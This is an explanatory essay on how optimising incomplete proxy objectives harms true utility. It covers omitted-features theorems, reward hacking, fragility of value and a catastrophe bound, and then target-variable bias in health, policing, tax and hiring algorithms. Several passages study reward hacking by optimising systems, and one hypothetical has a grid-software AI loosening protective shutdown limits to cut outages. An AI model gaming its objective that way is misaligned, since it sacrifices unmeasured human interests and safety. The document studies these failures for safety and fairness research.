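Leaving a feature out of an objective does no harm if pursuing the objective doesn't reduce that feature. A firm that maximises sales may still have polite staff, since polite staff tend to sell more. But its staff may well stop helping each other, because training a colleague takes time away from customers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) modelled this competition for resources mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, and Neth has since revised their account of when it does harm.

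### A world with limited resources

The model represents each state of the world, *s*, as a list of *L* features, such as sales and help to colleagues. Each feature has a lower bound *b*ᵢ. A cost function *C* measures the resources a state requires, and only states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 are feasible. Raising any feature increases *C*, so once *C*(*s*) reaches 0, one feature can increase only if another decreases.

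True utility *U*(*s*) measures how good a state is and rises with each of the state's *L* features. The proxy depends on only some of these features and rises with each one it includes. An optimiser moves the world from its starting state, through a series of feasible states, towards the highest possible proxy score. The results require no other assumptions about the route, so they apply to any search method that reaches that score.

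Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers maximise revenue plus engagement quality. In the simulation, true utility rose, levelled off and then fell. It eventually fell below its starting value whichever two features the proxy included.

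Some invented figures show why. Suppose that no feature can fall below zero, and that the platform starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards the two measured features, the platform passes through the best possible state, with 5 of each feature and a total of 20. The system continues until the platform has about 7.1 of each measured feature and none of the other two, a total of 14.1. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1, so it doesn't reveal that the total has peaked.

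### Why omitted features end at their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the optimiser settles on a state with the highest possible proxy score, every omitted feature is at its lower bound there. The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose the optimiser has settled on a state where an omitted feature, such as help to colleagues, is still above its lower bound.
2. Reduce that feature slightly. The proxy score stays the same, because the proxy ignores the feature, but the state now costs less.
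3. Spend the saving on a small increase in a feature that the proxy includes, such as sales. The new state is still feasible.
4. The proxy score has gone up, so the optimiser had not reached the highest possible score after all.

The second step works only if the omitted feature uses resources. If politeness uses none, or itself brings in sales, the optimiser has no reason to reduce it. The proof also assumes that the optimiser can change each feature separately, but a manager who controls only the bonus scheme may be unable to do that.

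The theorem holds even when true utility does not depend on the features in the proxy, so it also covers proxies that are only correlated with what matters. Suppose an employer cares only about honesty but uses sales as a proxy. If honesty takes time that staff could spend selling, maximising sales will drive honesty to its minimum, even if honest staff used to sell more. Neth suggests this helps explain why correlations disappear under optimisation pressure.

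### A firm with two features

Neth illustrates the theorem with a small example. Let *x* be a firm's sales and *y* the help its staff give each other. True utility is *x* + *y*, the proxy is *x*, and neither feature can fall below 0. A state is feasible if

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

Each extra unit of a feature takes twice the resources of the one before, so extremes use up resources quickly. True utility is highest when the resources are divided equally, with 2ˣ = 2ʸ = 10, so *x* = *y* ≈ 3.32 and true utility is about 6.64. Maximising sales instead reduces help to 0 and leaves 19 units of resources for sales, so *x* = log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 and true utility is only about 4.25.

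The table shows one route to that state for a firm that starts with 3 of each feature.

| Sales | Help | Resources used | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 20 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 20 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 20 | 4.25 |

At first the firm has spare resources, so it can raise sales without reducing help. After that, it has to give up help for every gain in sales, and each unit of help it gives up adds less to sales than the one before. Giving up the last unit raises sales by only 0.08.

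A firm that starts with 2 of each feature has a true utility of 4. Maximising sales takes it to the same final state, which is slightly better at 4.25. It would have done much better to stop when it had 4 of sales and 2 of help, worth 6. The same proxy and constraint harm one firm and benefit the other because the firms start from different states.

Neth measures the damage in two ways. The ideal proxy loss is how far the final state falls short of the best one, which here is about 2.4. The actual proxy loss is how far the final state falls short of the starting state, which is 1.75 for the firm that began at 6 and −0.25, a small gain, for the firm that began at 4. If measuring help as well would reduce utility by less than 2.4 units, the firm should measure it and maximise the true total.

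### The compactness condition

The theorem about omitted features does not by itself show that the final state is bad. Suppose a state is feasible if *x* + *y* ≤ 5, where *x* is sales and *y* is help, and true utility is 2*x* + *y*. Each unit of help the firm gives up allows one more unit of sales, which is worth twice as much. Maximising sales still drives help to its minimum, but the resulting state also maximises true utility.

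Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore looked for a condition that guarantees harm. Their condition is that, for any level of utility, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and are worth at least that much is compact, whether or not those states respect the lower bounds. Compact here means that the set includes its edges and doesn't stretch off to infinity. Roughly, changing the world enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.

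They proved that this condition holds exactly when every incomplete proxy is dangerous, meaning that maximising it will eventually push true utility to or below any given level, however low, if an omitted feature can fall far enough. In the example with two features, if help could fall to −10, perhaps because staff could sabotage each other, maximising sales would give a true utility of about 4.32 − 10 = −5.68.

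Compactness tends to hold when features have diminishing returns or rising costs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine the two in a quantity they call sensitivity,

(∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ) / (∂*C*/∂*s*ᵢ),

which is the utility that a little more of feature *i* adds for each unit of resources it uses. Compactness holds if every feature's sensitivity falls towards zero as the feature grows and never rises along the way. This result also requires each feature to contribute separately to utility and to cost, and the cost of an extra unit to stay above some positive minimum.

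Neth objects that compactness is too weak in one respect. The guarantee applies only if an omitted feature can fall far enough, and often it can't. Compactness holds for the firm that starts with 2 of each feature, yet the firm still gains, because help can't fall below zero. Compactness can even hold when the proxy leads to the best possible state. If help costs eight times as much as before and is worth half as much as sales, the constraint becomes 2ˣ + 2ʸ⁺³ ≤ 20 and true utility becomes 2*x* + *y*. The best feasible state then has no help, and maximising sales leads to it.

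In another respect, compactness is too strong, because it rules out any utility function with a floor. If no state can be worth less than 0, the set of states worth at least 0 includes every state and so extends to infinity. Neth rescales true utility to 1 / (1 + e^−(*x* + *y*)), which lies between 0 and 1. The state that was worth 6 now scores 0.998, and the one that was worth 4.25 scores 0.986. Every state keeps its rank and maximising sales leads to the same outcome, but compactness now fails. This objection is persuasive, since a firm can suffer from the loss of mutual help even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

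### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

In place of compactness, Neth proposes two conditions on how much the omitted features matter.

Minimal Balance holds if every feasible state with the highest true utility has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy sends all the omitted features to their minimum, so when the condition holds, it can't reach any of those states. Neth defends the condition by comparing the features to people bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. The best bargain would presumably leave something for the people left out of the proxy. But a firm can miss the best states and still improve on its starting point, as happens to the firm that starts with 2 of each feature.

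Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature starts above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Maximising the proxy must then eventually leave people worse off than doing nothing. The condition holds for the firm that starts with 3 of each feature, because every feasible state without help is worth at most 4.25, which is less than the starting state is worth. It fails for the firm that starts with 2 of each.

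| Condition | Result of maximising the proxy | What "true utility" has to be |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | True utility falls below any chosen level, if an omitted feature can fall far enough | A numerical scale, though its zero and its unit are arbitrary |
| Minimal Balance | The world misses the best feasible state | Any standard that picks out the best states |
| Actual Balance | The world ends up worse than it started | A ranking of states, which may have gaps |

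The weaker assumptions help when an employer has not decided how many lost sales a patient colleague is worth, because there is then no exact true utility to recover. For Actual Balance, the employer only has to judge that a firm whose staff showed no patience, however high its sales, would be worse than the firm is today.

However, the assumption of Actual Balance already contains much of the theorem's conclusion. It says that losing a certain feature would be worse than the status quo, and the theorem adds that maximising the proxy will lose that feature. People still have to establish the assumption case by case. Neth finds it plausible because the world is at least somewhat well-rounded, and he cites Chesterton's fence, the advice not to remove something before learning why it is there. The assumption is less plausible when the starting point is bad. For example, a firm close to bankruptcy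 might reasonably give up all its mutual help for more sales.

### Whether any proxy is safe at every step

These results describe where optimisation ends, but training often stops before that point, and designers cannot predict exactly where. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, therefore asked whether a proxy could be safe at every step, so that raising it never lowers the true reward. They call two rewards hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

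*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the return on one reward and lowers the return on the other.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy is hackable if raising its score can lower the true value. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but leaves out the kitchen is unhackable. The kitchen is worth no more than either of the other rooms, so leaving it out can never reverse a comparison between two sets of clean rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic at 1 and cleaning the other two rooms at 0, although their true values are 1 and 2. In this example, leaving rooms out is harmless if together they are worth no more than any single room the proxy counts.

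This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. When the proxy leaves out only the kitchen, a robot that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and does nothing else scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Switching from always cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the attic half the time therefore raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

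Skalse and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. If the system may follow any policy, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same score. This is because a policy's return is the sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the reward. When two sets of weights give different rankings, some small change in those frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other, and random policies make all such small changes possible. The result still holds when only policies that already score well on the proxy are considered. But if the system must choose from a finite list of policies, there is always at least one unhackable pair of rewards that meets neither condition.

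Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if a harmful change of policy exists, even if training never makes that change. The result therefore does not mean that harm will occur. They acknowledge that their definition is conservative and suggest studying proxies that are safe with high probability or under limited optimisation. Laidlaw and colleagues count a proxy as hacked only if the optimised policy does worse than the base policy, which allows for proxies that are imperfect but useful.

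### Harm when the proxy includes everything

A designer who accepts the theorem about omitted features might try to include every feature that anyone values. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) examine such "tradeoff proxies" in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. A tradeoff proxy rises with every valued feature, as true utility does, so it can go wrong only in how it trades one feature against another.

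Their theorem concerns the frontier, the feasible states where nobody can raise one feature without lowering another. If the set of feasible states is bounded, then for each state on the frontier there is some tradeoff proxy that leads to it under unlimited optimisation, so the worst such proxy leads to the worst state on the frontier. In one example, a system runs a restaurant, and its objective rises with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some objectives of this kind lead the system to serve as many meals as possible to completely dissatisfied customers, because that state is on the frontier.

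In the firm example, giving help too little weight has the same effect as leaving it out only when the error is large. Suppose the proxy is 20*x* + *y*. When help is at 0, adding a small amount ε of it reduces sales by about ε/19, so the score changes by about ε − 20ε/19, which is negative. The firm therefore provides no help at all, just as if the proxy had left help out. The milder error in the proxy 2*x* + *y* does much less damage. It leads to sales of about 3.74 and help of about 2.74, a state worth 6.47, which is only 0.17 less than the best.

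Cross and colleagues also consider tests that compare a system's values with people's values one state at a time. In one example, a system controls two railway switches, which gives four possible states. Its values match people's for three of them, but it assigns the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains crash. If people regard no state as perfect, there is always a proxy that misvalues only one state and leads to the worst outcome. In a continuous world, a test that allows even slight disagreement will pass some proxies that lead to the worst outcome, because the error can be confined to a tiny region around the worst state.

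These theorems establish only that harmful proxies exist. Cross and colleagues do not estimate how often training would produce one, and they admit that the proxy they construct for the continuous case is not natural. They expect the most natural proxies to agree well with human values when the test is strict. Their work is a good reason not to treat a high rate of agreement as proof of safety, but it doesn't show that systems that pass such tests are usually dangerous.

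Random errors in a proxy can also cause harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes findings that, among the very highest scorers, the correlation between score and goal falls towards zero if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme true values. Choosing still higher scorers then achieves nothing. If extreme errors are even more common, the correlation turns negative and further selection does harm. An employer who picks ten people from twenty thousand applicants could therefore end up with the ten whose sales the model had most overestimated.

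### How much a designer would have to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* deals with systems much more capable than people. The designer fixes the objective in advance, and it scores outcomes regardless of how the system brings them about. The system then learns how its environment works and finds the policy that maximises the objective.

The paper calls performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold *V*, which lies between two benchmarks. The first is the value of acting without any information about the environment or what the designer wants. A robot with an untrained network acts this way, and will probably just fall over. The second is the value that results when a highly capable system maximises an arbitrary reward, which may be far lower.

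Let *q* be the benchmark for an arbitrary reward plus half a standard deviation. Let *p* be the chance that a capable system could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments, for whichever outcome makes this chance highest. To avoid catastrophe, the objective must contain at least

(1/*p*) × [ *V* log₂(*V*/*q*) + (1 − *V*) log₂((1 − *V*)/(1 − *q*)) ]

bits of information about what the designer wants. The term in square brackets grows as *q* approaches zero, and it reflects how hard it is to identify one safe outcome. The factor 1/*p* arises because the designer doesn't know which safe outcomes will turn out to be possible, and so has to provide many alternatives.

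The bound is alarming only if these quantities are extreme. With *V* = 0.5, *q* = 0.001 and *p* equal to one in a million, it comes to about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is tiny compared with modern training data. The paper suggests much larger figures for a system that writes software for an electricity grid. Specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions of them. If the designer rewards such a system for reducing outages, it might loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, risking a much larger blackout. The designer could correct that mistake but could not list every mistake in advance.

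The proof also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Human preferences violate this assumption, since someone who objects to one blackout will object to most of them. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share the same value but still treats different groups as unrelated. The paper argues that the bound would remain large, assuming that a group is no easier to bring about than a single outcome within it. That seems doubtful for a broad group such as all outcomes where the power stays on, because a competent operator can nearly always achieve one of those. The theorem makes the danger precise, but it doesn't establish that real objectives fall short of the bound.

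But the same paper also proves that, however little information the designer can provide, some objective will do better than uninformed behaviour if the system optimises it only to a limited extent. The proof assumes that the best uninformed policies are not always equally good. It does not provide a method for finding the right objective or the right limit.

### Changing the proxy along the way

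Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also used the same model to consider what people could do to prevent the harm. They assumed compactness, as well as smooth utility and cost functions with no increasing returns.

One remedy is to hold all the omitted features constant. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility. The firm that starts with 3 of each feature would raise sales to 3.58 and leave help at 3, for a total of 6.58, just short of the best possible. But the optimiser would have to avoid affecting a long list of features, many of which nobody has identified.

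Another remedy is to change the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the optimiser might destroy a large amount of an omitted feature for a tiny gain in the proxy before anyone could react. The only safe choice would then be to switch the optimiser off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the optimiser is efficient, meaning it gives up an omitted feature only when this makes room for more of a measured one. Under that assumption, small improvements in the proxy are sure to raise true utility if the proxy always contains the most sensitive features. The remedy works only if people update the proxy before the world has changed much and keep the power to do so.

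Suppose the firm has reached 4 of sales and 2 of help. The sensitivity of sales is then 1 / (2⁴ ln 2), or about 0.09, and of help 1 / (2² ln 2), or about 0.36. An extra unit of resources would do four times as much good on help as on sales, so help should replace sales as the proxy. The firm should then shift resources back from sales to help until the two sensitivities are equal, which happens at the best state.

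Combining the two remedies gives the strongest guarantee. The process converges to the best feasible state if the proxy always contains the most sensitive feature and the least sensitive one, and everything else stays constant.

Neth replies that this requires measurements people don't have, which is why they used a proxy in the first place. They would have to be able to measure any feature when its turn came and, to calculate sensitivity, know how much each feature adds to true utility. They would also have to hold constant some features that they cannot observe. His own proposal, to stop when things get worse, requires knowing only whether true utility is rising or falling.

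His criticism is decisive for features that nobody can measure or has thought of. It is weaker when measurement is possible but expensive. A firm can't record every act of help as it happens, but it could survey its staff each quarter and change the bonus scheme when help becomes scarce. The survey would not give exact sensitivities, so the firm would no longer be guaranteed to reach the best state, but it could avoid the worst of the decline.

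A less ambitious aim is to update the proxy until optimising it can no longer make things worse than some existing reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, after its method uses feedback to repair a flawed reward, the best policy for the repaired reward does at least as well on the true reward as the reference policy. Whether continual updating can also prevent the catastrophes described in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* remains an open question.

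### What the theorems settle

The theorem about omitted features strongly supports the view that some measures should not be maximised at all. Where Actual Balance holds, a better optimiser only reaches the harmful state more reliably. But the conclusion applies to a fixed proxy that someone maximises without limit, not to every system that predicts how people will behave. A college that ranks applicants once a year by predicted grades may treat some of them badly, but a single ranking does not drive every omitted feature to its minimum.

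Engineers who see a bad proxy as a correctable error can reasonably point to the small loss from the proxy 2*x* + *y* and to the results on updating. However, the corrections depend on information from outside the proxy, because a designer who watches only the score cannot tell whether outcomes are improving or getting worse.

The proposal to model the facts first and add values later works as long as the model is used only for prediction. If a firm predicts both sales and help, a manager can choose the weights afterwards. But once the firm optimises the weighted total, anything it didn't predict becomes an omitted feature, and no choice of weights can protect it.

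All these theorems take true utility as given, so they can't determine whose values it should represent. People with different values may also disagree about whether a proxy is harmful. An owner who cares only about sales would not see the firm that ends up with no help as a failure, while its staff might think Actual Balance clearly held. Under these theorems, the choice of features matters more, because whoever decides what to leave out also decides what a strong optimiser will sacrifice.

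These results also don't show how soon the harm will occur. The results on omitted features concern the long run, and Neth notes that working out how fast a system approaches its final state requires further assumptions about the search. The unhackability result applies at any stage, but it shows only that a harmful step exists. In the table above, the firm is better off than at the start until sales reach 4, four-fifths of the way from their starting level to their maximum.

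## What changes when only the prediction target changes?

A proxy can do harm long before a system has fully optimised it. American hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to choose which patients receive extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of these in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). It predicted its target about equally well for black and white patients, but still gave black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients because its developer had chosen a questionable, perhaps wrong, target.

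### Cost as a stand-in for need

The algorithm served "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex health problems dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems want to enrol the patients who will benefit most. They assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs, so they try to predict need. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

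Nobody records need directly, so the developer chose to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. This was reasonable because sicker patients usually receive more care, insurance claims contain detailed information on costs, and the programmes aimed partly to save money. Non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies had built similar tools. The model's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medication and past costs, but not race.

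Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Outside researchers can rarely see how a commercial algorithm works, but this team had the algorithm's inputs, objective and scores. They also had the patients' later medical records, so they could compare the scores with both cost and health.

The scores showed little sign of bias when compared with cost. At the median score, black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

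When the scores were compared with health instead, black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. At that score, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26 per cent more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

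The two results are compatible because black patients generated lower costs than equally ill white patients. The difference was $1,801 a year between patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' biases may reduce the care that black patients receive. A model that predicted cost accurately would therefore underestimate how ill black patients were, and improving its cost predictions would not correct this.

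To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a programme without this gap. They compared white patients just above the threshold with black patients just below it, and swapped them whenever the black patient was sicker, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The share of black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A better model would not necessarily achieve the same result, because the simulation used the patients' actual conditions, which a model would have to predict. The simulation also only replaced white patients with black ones, although some white patients below the threshold may have been sicker than those above it.

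### Retraining on other targets

To test the choice of target, Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted: total costs, avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. They trained each model on two-thirds of their data, again without race, and tested it on the remaining third. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3 per cent.

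| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model trained on each target predicted it most accurately, but the other two were always close. A developer who compared only accuracy might have considered all three acceptable. Yet the share of black patients was almost twice as high when the target was chronic conditions as when it was total costs.

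Human judgement did little to correct the original algorithm. Doctors considered whether to enrol patients who scored above the 55th percentile, and 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled were black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 per cent, while choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have raised it to 26.9 per cent.

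The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, which covered 3,695,943 patients with commercial insurance. Among patients with the same scores, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the cost target with an index that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. Finding the disparity in national data is good evidence that the problem extended beyond one hospital. The size of the improvement is less surprising, since the new target included health, which the test measured.

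Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, revisited the case using the synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues published in place of confidential records. They converted the cost-based scores into predictions of chronic illness and grouped patients whose characteristics suggested similar levels of illness. They detected no overall error, but the scores underestimated illness in the sickest groups, which made up a third of the data, and overestimated it elsewhere.

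Black patients were over-represented in that third, and a gap between black and white patients remained within it. Correcting the scores of all very ill patients might not close that gap. The audit therefore helps to explain the original finding, but does not independently confirm it, because the synthetic data imitate the same hospital's records.

Changing the target can also help in tax auditing. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) examines models that choose which US taxpayers to audit. Suppose one taxpayer has a 0.8 probability of under-reporting their tax by $500, and another has a 0.2 probability of under-reporting it by $20,000. A model that predicts the probability of misreporting will rank the first taxpayer higher, while one that predicts the expected amount will rank the second higher, at $4,000 against $400. In the study, switching from the probability to the expected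 amount moved audits from lower-income to higher-income taxpayers and increased the revenue they recovered. The paper concludes that changing a poor target can sometimes work better than keeping it and adding a fairness constraint.

### Three routes to unequal results

Passi and Barocas, drawing on Barocas and Selbst, note that a target may be unevenly distributed across groups, or may be recorded less accurately or be harder to predict for some of them. An employer may have a good reason to want a quality that is unevenly distributed. But it could also choose such a target deliberately to exclude a group, or overlook another target that would serve its business equally well and exclude fewer people.

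An outcome that is more common in some groups than others causes difficulties even when the records are perfect. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows that a tool for predicting reoffending cannot meet several common standards of fairness at once if groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose 500 of 1,000 defendants in one group will reoffend, and 200 of 1,000 in another. A tool flags 70 per cent of the reoffenders in each group, and 70 per cent of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. In the first group, it correctly flags 350 people and wrongly flags 150 of the 500 who would not reoffend, or 30 per cent. In the second, it correctly flags 140 and wrongly flags 60 of 800, or 7.5 per cent. The tool does equally well in both groups on the first two measures, but people who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged if they are in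 the first group.

A target can also be harder to predict for one group than for another. Suppose a fifth of the applicants in each of two groups would do well in a job. The employer's information clearly distinguishes these applicants in the first group but is useless for doing so in the second, so the model gives everyone in the second group a probability of 0.2. If the employer interviews only applicants above 0.5, it will interview no one from the second group. Testing the model separately on each group would reveal this, and the employer could then look for better information or a target that the model can predict equally well for both groups.

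Inaccurate records are much harder to detect. In the health case, the insurance claims recorded cost accurately, but cost reflected need less accurately for black patients than for white ones. Obermeyer and colleagues discovered this only because they also had medical records.

### Why test scores cannot reveal biased arrest records

Courts and police forces often have no equivalent of those medical records. They want to predict crime, but their data record arrests. If police arrest only people who have committed an offence, then

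*P*(arrest) = *P*(offence) × *P*(arrest | offence).

Suppose 20 per cent of people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence in a given year. Police catch half of the offenders in the heavily policed neighbourhood and a quarter of those in the other, so the arrest rates are 10 and 5 per cent. A model trained on these arrests will learn that people in the first neighbourhood are twice as risky. If its developers test it on another year of arrests, its predictions will match the arrest rates exactly.

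Suppose instead that police catch half of the offenders in both neighbourhoods, but that only 10 per cent of people in the second commit an offence. The arrest rates are again 10 and 5 per cent, and the model gets the same test score, but this time it is right about who offends. Developers cannot distinguish the two cases using arrest data, however much they collect, because the data reflect only the product of the probability that someone offends and the probability that an offender is arrested. They need outside evidence about how often an offence leads to an arrest.

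Giving a model more information can even make it worse. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) describes a simulation in which one model predicted future arrests from past arrests alone, while another also used the person's neighbourhood. Adding the neighbourhood improved predictions of arrests, because people in heavily policed areas were more likely to get caught, but it worsened predictions of who would commit a crime. Kleinberg and colleagues' argument for using the most accurate predictor therefore holds only if a model that better predicts the recorded target also better predicts the outcome people care about.

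*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) finds that arrest rates for violent crime vary considerably by place and type of offence. For assault and robbery, they were generally higher for white offenders than for black offenders. A developer who assumed that arrests always exaggerate offending by black people could therefore correct a model in the wrong direction. The paper also cautions that its estimates of the link between race and arrest depended on which crimes it included.

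Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, offer a partial remedy. Analysts can check whether their conclusions hold under a range of assumptions about how inaccurate the records are for each group. In the example above, if police catch between a quarter and a half of offenders in the second neighbourhood, between 10 and 20 per cent of its residents offend. It could therefore have anywhere from half as much crime as the first neighbourhood to the same amount. Fogliato and colleagues applied their method to two real criminal justice data sets and found that even small biases in the arrest records could cast doubt on a conclusion about a tool's fairness.

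### Redefining a good employee

Even with perfect records, employers may not agree on what to measure. *Fairness-Aware Interactive Target Variable Definition* (Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues, 2025) presents FairTargetSim, a simulator that lets people try out different definitions of a good employee. It uses real results from eleven cognitive tests, which the researchers grouped into memory, processing speed, reasoning, attention and behavioural restraint.

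The user sets five sliders to show how much each trait matters in a good employee, then sets them again to create a second definition. For each definition, the simulator works out everyone's weighted average score and randomly picks 100 "good" employees from the top 15 per cent. It labels everyone else as not good and trains a model to recognise people who resemble the chosen 100. The two models use the same type of algorithm and the same test results, so the user can see how changing the definition affects who gets the job.

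The simulator compares the models' choices by gender, age, education and nationality. It also compares their error rates and shows how each model ranks particular applicants. Gala and colleagues report that changing the definition often greatly changes the models' error rates and which groups they select. For example, if one group tends to do better on memory and another on attention, giving more weight to memory favours the first group. In one illustration, the median score of American candidates was about 0.57 under one definition and 0.63 under the other.

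These results come from real people's tests, but the tests do not measure how well anyone did at work. Users supply the definitions of a good employee because the researchers had no access to the targets that employers use. Some of the difference between two models may be due to chance, because the simulator picks its good employees at random. Gala and colleagues have not yet studied whether using the simulator changes how people design hiring systems. The simulator is useful for showing that the definition can matter, but it cannot show how much it matters in a typical firm.

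Real employers usually pick out current staff they consider good and look for applicants who resemble them. Gala and colleagues suggest consulting several managers, or combining measures such as sales, time to promotion and length of service. An employer could then try different weights on those measures before choosing a target, but it would still have to decide which of the resulting groups of employees it wanted.

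### Whether cost was simply the wrong measure

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that developers can fix biases of this kind by choosing better targets, without a new statistical technique. On this view, the health algorithm had a specification error. The programme was supposed to find patients with complex health needs, but its developer used cost as the target, and the mistake was visible in the medical records.

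The retraining results support this view more strongly than the racial gap does. The model that predicted avoidable costs found 21.5 per cent of those costs and 13.0 per cent of chronic illness, compared with 18.7 and 10.5 per cent for the model that predicted total costs. Anyone who wanted the programme to prevent emergencies or help the sickest patients should therefore have preferred the avoidable-cost model, whatever they thought about race. Total costs were the better target only for finding the most expensive patients, which would be an odd aim for programmes that mainly work by preventing medical crises and do not reduce costs overall.

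But this comparison does not settle what need is. Avoidable costs and chronic conditions are both sensible measures, and they rank patients differently. A model that counts conditions will rank a patient with six mild conditions that flare up from time to time above one with severe heart failure who is likely to need several hospital stays. A model that predicts avoidable costs may do the reverse. A simple count also gives an underactive thyroid the same weight as cancer. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that health has many dimensions and no single precise measure.

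Chronic conditions can also go unrecorded. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that poor care and barriers to access lead to under-diagnosis, so a count of diagnoses may repeat some of the bias in costs. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) tested this with data that recorded both who had diabetes and who had been diagnosed with it. Ordinary models trained on the diagnoses underestimated the risk of diabetes. A model that allowed for the effect of health insurance on diagnosis did better, but its developers had to use prior knowledge to estimate that effect. If black patients in the hospital study were more likely to have undiagnosed conditions, the true gap in health was larger than 26 per cent. The researchers used blood tests and blood pressure readings, which reduces this concern, but only for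 patients who had them.

In *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone (2025) argues that there is no general conflict between fairness and accuracy, because accuracy always depends on which output variable someone has chosen. The health case is an example. Replacing total costs with chronic conditions made the model less accurate about cost and more accurate about illness, so whether it became less accurate overall depends on what it was for. But Cofone also calls the choice of output variable arbitrary, which goes too far. Once a health system has said it wants to prevent emergencies, data can show that some targets serve this purpose badly.

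Developers can also use data to measure the trade-offs between targets. When the target changes from avoidable costs to chronic conditions, the selected group's share of avoidable costs falls from 21.5 to 18.2 per cent, its share of chronic conditions rises from 13.0 to 14.8 per cent, and the proportion of its patients who are black rises from 21.0 to 26.7 per cent. Further analysis of the same records cannot settle how much avoidable spending it is worth missing to reach more chronic illness, or whether a programme should aim to reduce racial inequality as a goal in its own right. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a statistical tool that compares the same three targets using only 1,024 patient records. Such a tool can help a developer detect a biased target, but it cannot settle those questions either.

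A health system could test the assumption that the neediest patients benefit most by choosing at random which eligible patients to enrol and seeing whom the programme helped. This would address Wang and colleagues' concern that accurate predictions may not lead to good decisions. However, the researchers would first have to decide whether "helped" meant fewer emergency visits, better control of chronic illness or a longer life, and a patient might gain in one of these ways but not another.

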